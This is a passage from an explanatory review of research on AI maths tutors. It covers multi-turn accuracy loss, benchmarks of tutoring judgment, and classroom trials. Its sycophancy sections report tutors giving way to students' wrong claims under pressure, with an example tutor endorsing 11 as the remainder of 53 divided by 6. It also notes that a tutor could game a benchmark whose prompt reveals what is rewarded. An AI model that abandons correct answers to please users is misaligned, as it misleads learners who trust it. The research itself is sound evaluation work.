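| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 92.9% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2% | 89.3% | 64.3% |
| o3 | 81.6% | 80.0% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 62.6% | 37.4% |

*Accuracy on word problems from GSM8K, for six of the 15 models.*

Across all 15 models, average accuracy on these problems fell from 87% to 60%. Accuracy barely fell with the list, so dividing the problems into messages was the main cause. Some scores on the original problems, including o3's, look too low, since the best models of that time got about 95% of GSM8K right. Faulty questions or marking errors may explain this, but they would affect the scores in all three columns.

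The study also covered five other kinds of task, such as programming and summarising. Across all six, scores fell by an average of 39% compared with the original instructions. The models' best runs scored only about 16% lower, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model could often still do the task, but much less reliably.

Laban and colleagues identified four likely causes. Models guessed at missing details and answered too soon, then relied too much on their earlier wrong answers. They gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. They also wrote long replies and could later treat the assumptions in them as facts from the user. The two reasoning models did no better than the others, and their replies were about a third longer.

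Across four of the tasks combined, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it received the original instructions and 59.1% when it received them one piece per message. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the second score to 76.6%. A student can do much the same by typing the whole problem into a new conversation, which also removes the earlier wrong answers.

The effect persists in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and that the average loss shrank only from 39% to 33%. That figure covers all six tasks, with no separate result for mathematics. *Found in Conversation* (2026) found losses of at least 31% on problems derived from GSM8K. Its training method recovered 75% to 100% of the lost accuracy but made the smallest model worse at problems given all at once.

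The newest replication, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), tested systems that search documents to answer questions. These systems were also less accurate when the question arrived over several messages. At least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy, so the loss is avoidable, though the study did not test mathematics.

A tutoring product that sets its own exercises avoids part of the problem because the tutor has the full question from the start. But the student's work still arrives in pieces, and a tutor that guesses the student's method from the first line may keep that guess after later lines contradict it.

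### Taking over a real session

Over several messages, a tutor also has to decide how much help to give. A student who has just found three remainders correctly on division by 8 may be ready to explain why a remainder can never be 8, while one confused by the first division may need to draw groups of 8.

In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues tested this judgment with TutorMoments, which starts from real one-to-one sessions with American pupils in grades 2 to 7. Experienced mathematics teachers marked moments when the tutor should have given support or asked for harder thinking. In one, a pupil starting a new problem had said they needed no help, but the tutor still led them through every step. A teacher noted that this took away the pupil's chance to work independently and hid what they understood.

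A language model reads the session up to such a moment and takes over as tutor. It writes three messages, and Claude Opus 4.6, playing the student, writes two. Another model then compares the tutor's actions with what most of the teachers recommended. The researchers used 520 moments, half suited to support and half to challenge.

Each tutor received two prompts. The plain one told it to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The detailed one explained when to support a student, when to set a greater challenge, and why too much help is a problem.

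| Tutor | Suitable challenge, plain prompt | Suitable challenge, detailed prompt | Avoids too much help, plain prompt | Avoids too much help, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.8% | 83.1% | 46.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.3% | 71.2% | 54.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.8% | 64.6% | 59.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 53.1% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.3% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 59.8% |

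*Five of the seven models. The challenge scores cover only moments suited to a challenge, and the tutor also had to avoid helping too much.*

With the plain prompt, every model usually missed the chance to challenge a student. So did the human tutors, who scored 18.2% on challenge and 49.6% on avoiding too much help. Ai2, the research institute that led the work, warns in its announcement, *TutorMoments* (2026), against concluding that models tutor better than people. The teachers had looked for moments when the human tutor could have done better, so the sample shows the human tutors at their weaker moments.

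The detailed prompt raised every score, but it also described what the test would reward. A tutor could do well by offering some support and some challenge at every moment, without judging what the student needed. To check for this, the researchers sorted the tutors' actions into types and compared how often each type occurred in the two kinds of moment. If *p*ᵢ is the share of type *i* in moments suited to challenge and *q*ᵢ is its share in moments suited to support, the difference is

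*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

*D* is 0 when a tutor uses the same mix of actions in both kinds of moment. For Claude Opus 4.8, it was about 0.18 with either prompt, similar to the human tutors. The detailed prompt made the model challenge students far more often, but the model did not distinguish more sharply between the two kinds of moment. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, *D* rose from 0.13 to 0.35, which is better evidence that the model adapted to the student.

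The scores for challenge are also less certain than those for support. In a check against teachers' descriptions of human tutoring, the scoring model found only 55% of the challenges the teachers had noted. The scoring model was Claude Opus 4.8, one of the tutors in the test, and it may have given higher scores to its own style. TutorMoments also does not check whether the tutor's mathematics is right, so a tutor could make a false statement and still score highly.

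### A correction the tutor takes back

Sycophancy means agreeing with a student's wrong claim because the student wants agreement. Suppose a student is asked for the remainder when 53 is divided by 6, subtracts 7 × 6 = 42, and answers 11. The tutor first explains that 11 still contains another 6, so the quotient is 8 and the remainder is 5.

The student objects that the class notes describe the remainder as "what is left over" and that 7 × 6 + 11 = 53. The student adds that they have been wrong all week and would like to be right for once. In its second reply, the tutor apologises and agrees that 11 is a valid remainder under the method in the notes.

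The tutor fails in this second reply. The student's equation is true, but a remainder on division by 6 must be between 0 and 5. Since 5 leaves remainder 5, the mistake will later lead the student to conclude that 53 and 5 are not congruent modulo 6, although their difference, 48, is a multiple of 6.

A firm, kind reply would credit the student's correct subtraction without withdrawing the correction. The tutor could begin, "Your equation is correct, and you do have 11 left over. Can you make one more group of 6 from it?" Once the student reaches 5, the tutor can suggest checking whether the notes also require the remainder to be smaller than the divisor.

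Some replies are harder to judge. In a problem about division by 6, a tutor might write that 11 is one way to give the remainder, although many teachers prefer a number below 6. This is tactful and hints at the right answer, but it presents part of the definition, that a remainder must be less than the divisor, as a preference.

### Three kinds of pressure

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a test of how tutors respond when students push back. It has 360 misconceptions, 60 from each of six subjects, including mathematics. One language model wrote them and another checked them. In each conversation, the student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor gives a second reply, which is the only one scored.

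The student pushes back by defending the mistake with advanced ideas that don't belong in the lesson, appealing to an authority such as class notes, or asking the tutor not to call the answer wrong. In the example above, a student using advanced ideas might argue that 11 and 5 belong to the same residue class modulo 6, which is true because they differ by 6, but does not make 11 the remainder. Each kind of pushback comes in three versions, in which the student sounds hesitant, fairly sure or very sure. That makes nine conversations per misconception and 3,240 in all, of which 2,268 formed the final test.

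| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced ideas out of place | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Appeal to feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two models gave way to students at almost the same overall rate but had different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 rarely accepted a misplaced technical argument, but it gave way more than twice as often when the student appealed to notes or feelings. Claude resisted emotional appeals better than GPT-5.2 did, but it was worse at resisting advanced language.

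The student's confidence mattered less than one might expect. GPT-5.2 gave way to appeals to notes and feelings at about the same rate whether the student sounded hesitant or sure. Claude, however, gave way to appeals to advanced ideas in 27.0% of conversations with a hesitant student, compared with 12.3% and 14.3% of those with the two more confident versions of the student.

In mathematics, the two tutors together gave way in 103 of about 756 replies (13.6%). In just over half of those cases, the tutor adopted the student's misplaced advanced argument. Claude was especially prone to this, giving way in 26.2% of the mathematics conversations where the student used such an argument. This may be partly because mathematics offers many true statements that a student can use in the wrong place, as the residue-class argument shows.

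These rates depend heavily on which model does the judging. The same two models acted as judges and disagreed on 530 of the 4,529 replies, or 11.7%. GPT-5.2 flagged 120 replies as sycophantic, while Claude flagged 634. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, but it was also lenient toward Claude's, so favouring its own replies is probably not the main reason for its lower count.

Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 disputed replies and classed 520 of them as sycophantic. They also checked a sample of replies on which the judges had agreed, and classed as sycophantic 10 of the 98 that both judges had passed. If the same share of all the replies that both judges passed were sycophantic, the overall rate would be about 23% instead of 14%. That estimate rests on a small sample and on the judgment of two researchers who had designed the test, so a less strict reader might get a much lower figure.

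Another gap in the test is that the student is always wrong, so a tutor that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. A fairer test would include students who push back with good reason, such as one who answers 3 to the remainder-3 exercise and insists on it after the tutor says 63.

### When giving ground is good teaching

Kasneci and Kasneci consider several objections to their position, including that agreeing too readily is a flaw in quality rather than a safety problem, and that better prompts and existing tests of factual accuracy could deal with it. They answer that a tutoring error can do lasting harm because students trust the tutor and rarely check its answers. They add that tests of factual accuracy miss the problem unless someone argues with the model. This second point is convincing whether the failure is called a quality flaw or a safety problem, since the tutor in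 the 53 ÷ 6 example would have passed a test that ended after its first reply.

Another objection is that a tutor should often defer to the class. Teachers choose notation and conventions, and a tutor that contradicts them may confuse the student. For example, under the usual school definition, −7 divided by 3 leaves remainder 2, because −7 = −3 × 3 + 2. Some programming languages give −1, because they round the quotient toward zero. If a student's programming notes give −1, the tutor should accept it and explain the convention. But the tutor should correct a student who says that 53 divided by 6 leaves remainder 11, because no common convention gives that answer.

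Blunt correction may also do harm, because feedback sometimes lowers performance and a discouraged student may stop trying. If so, a tutor that softens its correction may be making a sensible trade between accuracy and the student's feelings.

Kasneci and Kasneci accept that tact, caution and respect for class conventions can all be appropriate. They count a reply as a failure only if the tutor, after pressure to agree, endorses or substantially blurs a misconception that it should correct at the student's level. This definition works well for most remainder problems, where the right answer is not in doubt. But judges can reasonably disagree about whether a reply "substantially blurs" a misconception if it reassures the student first and corrects the mistake only faintly.

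### What simulated students cannot show

Simulated students are useful because every tutor can be tested with the same student, thousands of conversations cost little, and no child learns something false during the experiment. Gupta and colleagues had evaluators play the student for that last reason.

But simulated students tend to learn too easily. In trial runs of TutorMoments, they succeeded unnaturally often, even though each had a description of a real pupil's behaviour and misconceptions and could read the whole original session. Zhang and colleagues therefore score only what the tutor does. An easily persuaded student can make a poor explanation look effective, which may be why the simulated student in the *MisconceptDialogue* experiment did about as well whether its tutor had the right or the wrong diagnosis.

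Simulated users are also more orderly than people. The one in the study by Laban and colleagues always supplied every fact eventually and never changed its mind, so the researchers think that losses in real conversations are probably larger. However, few people reveal a problem in as many small pieces. In a smaller experiment, splitting the instructions into just two pieces made two models much less reliable.

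In EduFrameTrap, every student pushes back once, using wording from a fixed list, so the failure rates apply to conversations in which a student has objected. To estimate how often a tutor would give way in a classroom, a school would also need to know how often its students object. If students objected in one conversation out of 20, a tutor that gave way to 14% of objections would give way in about 7 conversations out of 1,000. Students who learned that objecting works might object more often.

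A simulated student also cannot show what a real student would remember a week later. In the 53 ÷ 6 exchange, a language model playing the student can take the tutor's hint and answer 5, but a real student might type 5 just to end the conversation and still write 11 on the next test.

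## Trials with students

Trials with students can measure what students learn and how often a tutor makes mistakes in ordinary use. Few trials measure both, because counting mistakes requires reading thousands of messages and measuring learning requires testing students after they stop using the tutor.

To measure learning, researchers usually assign students at random to a tutor or to some other help, then compare test scores. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a clear difference in scores probably comes from the help. Researchers often give this difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

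### How often early chatbots were wrong

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains …* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) evaluates worked hints that an early version of ChatGPT wrote for algebra and statistics problems. The hints for 32% of the problems failed the researchers' quality checks.

They then had the model solve each problem several times and kept a solution with the most common answer. This cut the failure rate to almost zero in algebra but only to 13% in statistics. Voting works when correct solutions agree and wrong ones differ. Suppose each solution has a two-thirds chance of being right, independently of the others. At least three of five solutions will then be right 79% of the time. If no two wrong solutions agree, two right ones are enough, and the vote succeeds about 95% of the time.

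Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake, such as answering 63 to the remainder-3 exercise. Such repeated mistakes may explain why more errors remained after voting in statistics, though harder problems could also be the reason. Voting on final answers also does not check the steps, so the winning solution may still contain a wrong step.

Learners gained about as much from ChatGPT's hints as from hints written by human tutors. But Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that a person had to check ChatGPT's hints first. The 32% failure rate is for unchecked hints.

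In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, and students saw its errors. It took a wrong approach in 42% of cases and made arithmetic errors in 8%. GPT-4 is now very old, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

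The tutoring version had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Its prompt also contained solutions written by teachers, which removed most of the errors because the model no longer had to solve the problem. A school can supply solutions for exercises it sets, but not for a question a student brings from elsewhere.

According to the website Live in the Future, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than the group without AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. On a later exam, which everyone took without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that had practiced without AI. Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as that group.

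The experiment can't show how much the ordinary chatbot's errors contributed to the lower exam scores, because the two versions differed in both accuracy and willingness to give answers. Copying an answer deprives a student of practice even when the answer is correct. The tutoring version's results do show that accurate help can greatly raise practice scores without any lasting benefit.

### A trial in which tutors checked every message

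*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the Eedi platform offered either a prewritten hint or a text chat. The chat was randomly assigned either to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM, Google's teaching model, supervised by a human tutor.

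The supervising tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it. No student used LearnLM without a tutor, so the trial compared tutoring with the model's help to tutoring without it.

Tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. Including drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji, raises the share to 76.4%. The remaining drafts were not necessarily wrong. Tutors made 44.3% of their edits to adjust the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience, and 19.5% to adjust the tone.

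The trial found five factual errors, or about one in 720 drafts. However, the tutors looked for errors only among the 926 drafts they had changed, so the count excludes any mistakes in the 2,691 drafts they approved. If the approved drafts contained errors at the same rate as the edited ones, there would be about 15 more. The number of missed errors is probably lower, since a tutor who saw an error would normally correct it.

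LearnLM's task was also easier than that of many tutors. Its prompt included the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind that answer. Eedi can provide this explanation because its questions are multiple-choice, so its teachers can work out in advance why a student might choose each wrong option. A tutor that has to find the mistake in a student's own working could make many more errors.

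| What students did after the help | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the same question on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered at least one question on the topic correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Solved the first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

*The second row counts the second attempt and any further attempts at a similar question. Guessing would give about 33%, 67% and 25%.*

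When students retried the same question, they did much better after either kind of chat than after hints. This is a weak test of learning, because a student who has just discussed a question may only remember which option is right. Performance on the next topic is a better test, because students had to answer a new question without help.

Students did best on the next topic after a chat with LearnLM, but its lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. Eedi has warned against treating the trial as definitive proof. The trial also measured this result within weeks, so it does not show what students remembered months later.

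Tutor CoPilot, a related program, suggests replies to human tutors during a session but leaves the writing to them. In a trial, students whose tutors had the program were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students of the least experienced tutors gained the most. Tutors with the program asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. As in the LearnLM trial, a person could stop a false statement from reaching the student.

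### Two years with Khanmigo

Oreopoulos and Low studied what happens when students have access to a tutor but must start the conversation themselves. Their trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with its tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial sessions for students who were behind in mathematics. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

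Being in a grade chosen for the program raised scores by an average of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This average includes students who left the remedial sessions as they improved. Taking part for the whole second year raised scores by an estimated 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The program cost about $15 per student per year.

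Khanmigo probably contributed little to these gains. The gain per hour of practice was within the range that earlier research found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Among students using the program, those who mastered more skills improved more. After the researchers accounted for skills mastered, students who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more. This comparison is weaker than the main result because students chose how much to chat, but it agrees with the records of how they used the tutor.

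In the second year, 96% of the students whose records the researchers examined sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the typical student used it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. Of the messages students sent during exercises, 39.4% were short answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 12.6% showed little effort, such as "idk", and 9.3% had nothing to do with the work, such as a request for an essay on the history of pizza.

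Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The tests of diagnosis described earlier usually give the model a full solution to examine, but even a tutor that can find the first wrong step has little chance to do so if the student types only "48".

In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically soon after the page loaded, but the researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, describes a larger redesign since the trial. Khanmigo now offers help automatically after a wrong answer, and Khan Academy plans to give students credit for using it to correct a mistake.

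Students have used other tutors more. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) describes Goblins, a practice website where students can talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. About half of 6,000 Arizona students used it for at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. Teachers chose which students got problems instead of assigning them at random, and the regular users may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

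Using software more does not guarantee learning either. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial of a reading program in which human tutors persuaded pupils to use the software more, but the pupils' reading did not improve.

The Khanmigo trial measured scores and use, so it can't show how often the tutor was wrong. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, told Barshay that the organisation had gone to great lengths to reduce the risk of incorrect teaching, but a school would still need to know the tutor's error rate.

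### One lesson with and without a tutor

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested more directly what an AI tutor adds. In March 2026, they gave more than 6,000 students in the same county one class period on NUMI, a practice platform built for research. Every student had videos, exercises and immediate feedback. After a mistake, some students saw a worked solution, while others worked through the problem with an AI tutor.

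The tutor was meant to make students think before it explained. When a student asked how to start, it offered two first steps, one correct and one based on a common misconception. It identified the correct step only after the student had chosen.

The researchers also varied when students could move on. Half the students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before leaving an exercise, and the others could leave sooner. The researchers expected the first group to take more interest in the tutor's help.

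To measure what students remembered, the trial used two topics for each grade and randomly assigned each student to practise one. A week later, everyone answered two questions on each topic. If practice worked, students should do better on the topic they practised than on the other.

Among students without the AI tutor, those required to get three correct answers in a row completed 4.62 more questions in the first exercise, and the share who reached three in a row was 28.7 percentage points higher. They remembered no more a week later. A run of three is weak evidence of understanding, because a student with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly will need only 14 questions on average to get one.

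The AI tutor slowed students down, and they completed about one question fewer in the first exercise. But after a mistake, they were more likely to get the next question right. A week later, among students who had needed three correct answers in a row, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the question that matched the first exercise. They did no better on the corresponding question from the topic they had not practised, which suggests that the tutor helped them learn the material.

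The gain was marginally significant, so it could be due to chance. It is also the most favourable of several comparisons, although the researchers had a good reason to focus on the first exercise, because nearly everyone reached it, whereas the tutor affected who reached the second. Three points would be a reasonable gain from a single lesson if it held up in a longer trial. The lessons covered topics such as fractions, percentages and equations, but not remainders or solids. The main outcomes did not include the accuracy of the tutor's messages.

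### Two Cambridge studies

Two apparently separate studies linked to the University of Cambridge appeared in the news within days of each other in late 2026, and both found human tutors more effective than AI. Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan, education researchers at the university, published a randomised experiment in the *British Journal of Educational Technology*. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the university's publishing and examinations arm, announced its own study on 1 December.

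Ennion and McLellan's *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* (2026) describes an experiment with students aged 16 to 18 at one English sixth-form college. The researchers randomly assigned them to a human tutor, Khan Academy's AI tutor, or a web search engine with its AI features turned off. Students worked on difficult mathematics questions in two 20-minute rounds. Both kinds of tutor gave hints but withheld answers.

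*研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by the Chinese website East Money, gives the main results from an analysis of 149 students' answers. Students with a human tutor solved the most problems and reported the largest fall in difficulty between the two rounds. Students with the AI tutor reported putting in more effort than those with a human tutor, which can be a good sign but may also mean that the help was harder to use.

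After the task, 19.2% of the AI group reported feeling stressed, compared with 5.8% of the human-tutor group and 32% of the search group. Each group had only about 50 students, so the difference between the AI and human-tutor groups is roughly ten students versus three, and its true size is uncertain. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to try hard problems afterwards.

Students had support in both rounds, so the number of problems they solved measures how well they worked with help, not what they could later do alone. The published findings do not include an error rate for the AI tutor. The researchers could probably calculate one, because the University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025) says they recorded the tutoring conversations.

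The other study does address accuracy. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (2026) describes teaching with AI as "fast and largely accurate" but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. This fits the ratings of tutor replies, in which strong models more often gave away too much than got the mathematics wrong.

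A tutor described as "largely accurate" could make one error in 20 messages or one in 1,000. A student who reads 30 messages a week would see more than one error a week at the first rate and about one every eight months at the second. The British government plans to provide AI tutors to disadvantaged students, and the researchers told Tes that the evidence for such tools is lacking.

### Whether students notice errors

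The harm an error does depends partly on whether the student notices it. None of these trials deliberately put errors in a tutor's help and counted how many students noticed them. Students in Bastani and colleagues' experiment encountered many real errors, but researchers cannot tell from exam scores which ones the students noticed.

In the Khanmigo records, only about one student message in seven asked a question or explained a step, and a student has to do one of these to challenge the tutor. Students may have noticed errors without mentioning them, or checked an answer on the exercise page. But a company that relies on complaints to find its tutor's mistakes would probably miss many of them.

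An experiment on remainder problems could test this directly. Some students would see a correct solution to the remainder-3 exercise, and others an incorrect one that ends with 57 or 63. All of them would mark any line they thought was wrong. The marks on the correct solutions would show how often students mistake a correct line for an error.

The two wrong answers would test different kinds of checking. A student who tries the three divisions will reject 57 but accept 63, and can catch that error only by asking whether a smaller number works. Students who came to the tutor because they did not understand remainders might manage the divisions but are less likely to think of looking for a smaller number.

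A few days later, the researchers could give everyone a similar problem without help. If students who had seen the wrong solution did worse, the researchers could compare those who had noticed the error with those who had not. They would need to adjust for ability, since stronger students notice more errors and also do better on tests.

### Why accuracy and learning need separate tests

A trial can find learning gains even if the tutor makes mistakes. In the Khanmigo trial, most of the gain probably came from practice, and students consulted the tutor in only about a sixth of the exercises where they made a mistake. If the tutor had been wrong in 5% of those conversations, its errors would have reached fewer than 1% of those exercises, and the test scores would have looked almost the same.

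Even when students use a tutor constantly, a trial may be too small to detect the harm from rare errors. Suppose a tutor gives a wrong explanation in 2% of sessions, and each wrong explanation lowers the student's chance of solving the next problem from 66% to 36%. The average success rate then falls by only 0.6 percentage points. In the LearnLM trial, the plausible range for the difference between the two kinds of tutor was almost 14 points wide. The trial could not have detected a 0.6-point drop, even though the errors would matter a great deal to the students who saw them.

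A tutor may also make errors on topics that the final test doesn't cover. It could teach fractions well and remainders badly, and a test on fractions would show only the gain. General trials of school mathematics are therefore weak evidence of how well a tutor teaches number theory or inscribed solids, which may take up only a few lessons.

Accuracy does not ensure learning. In a university trial that Barshay describes, 15 of 30 professors added an AI assistant to courses in subjects from English to biology. Students in those courses became less engaged and got lower grades. Even an accurate assistant can have this effect, because students may study less when they expect it to help them.

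A trial can measure both the tutor's error rate and what students learn if the researchers keep the conversations. Students could take a test without the tutor, and teachers who don't know the results could check a random sample of the tutor's messages for false statements. The sample should include messages that nobody edited or complained about, since those are where unnoticed errors would be. To estimate an error rate near one in 1,000, the teachers would have to read many thousands of messages. In 3,000 messages they would expect to find only three errors, and if they did find three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 5,000 to one in 340.
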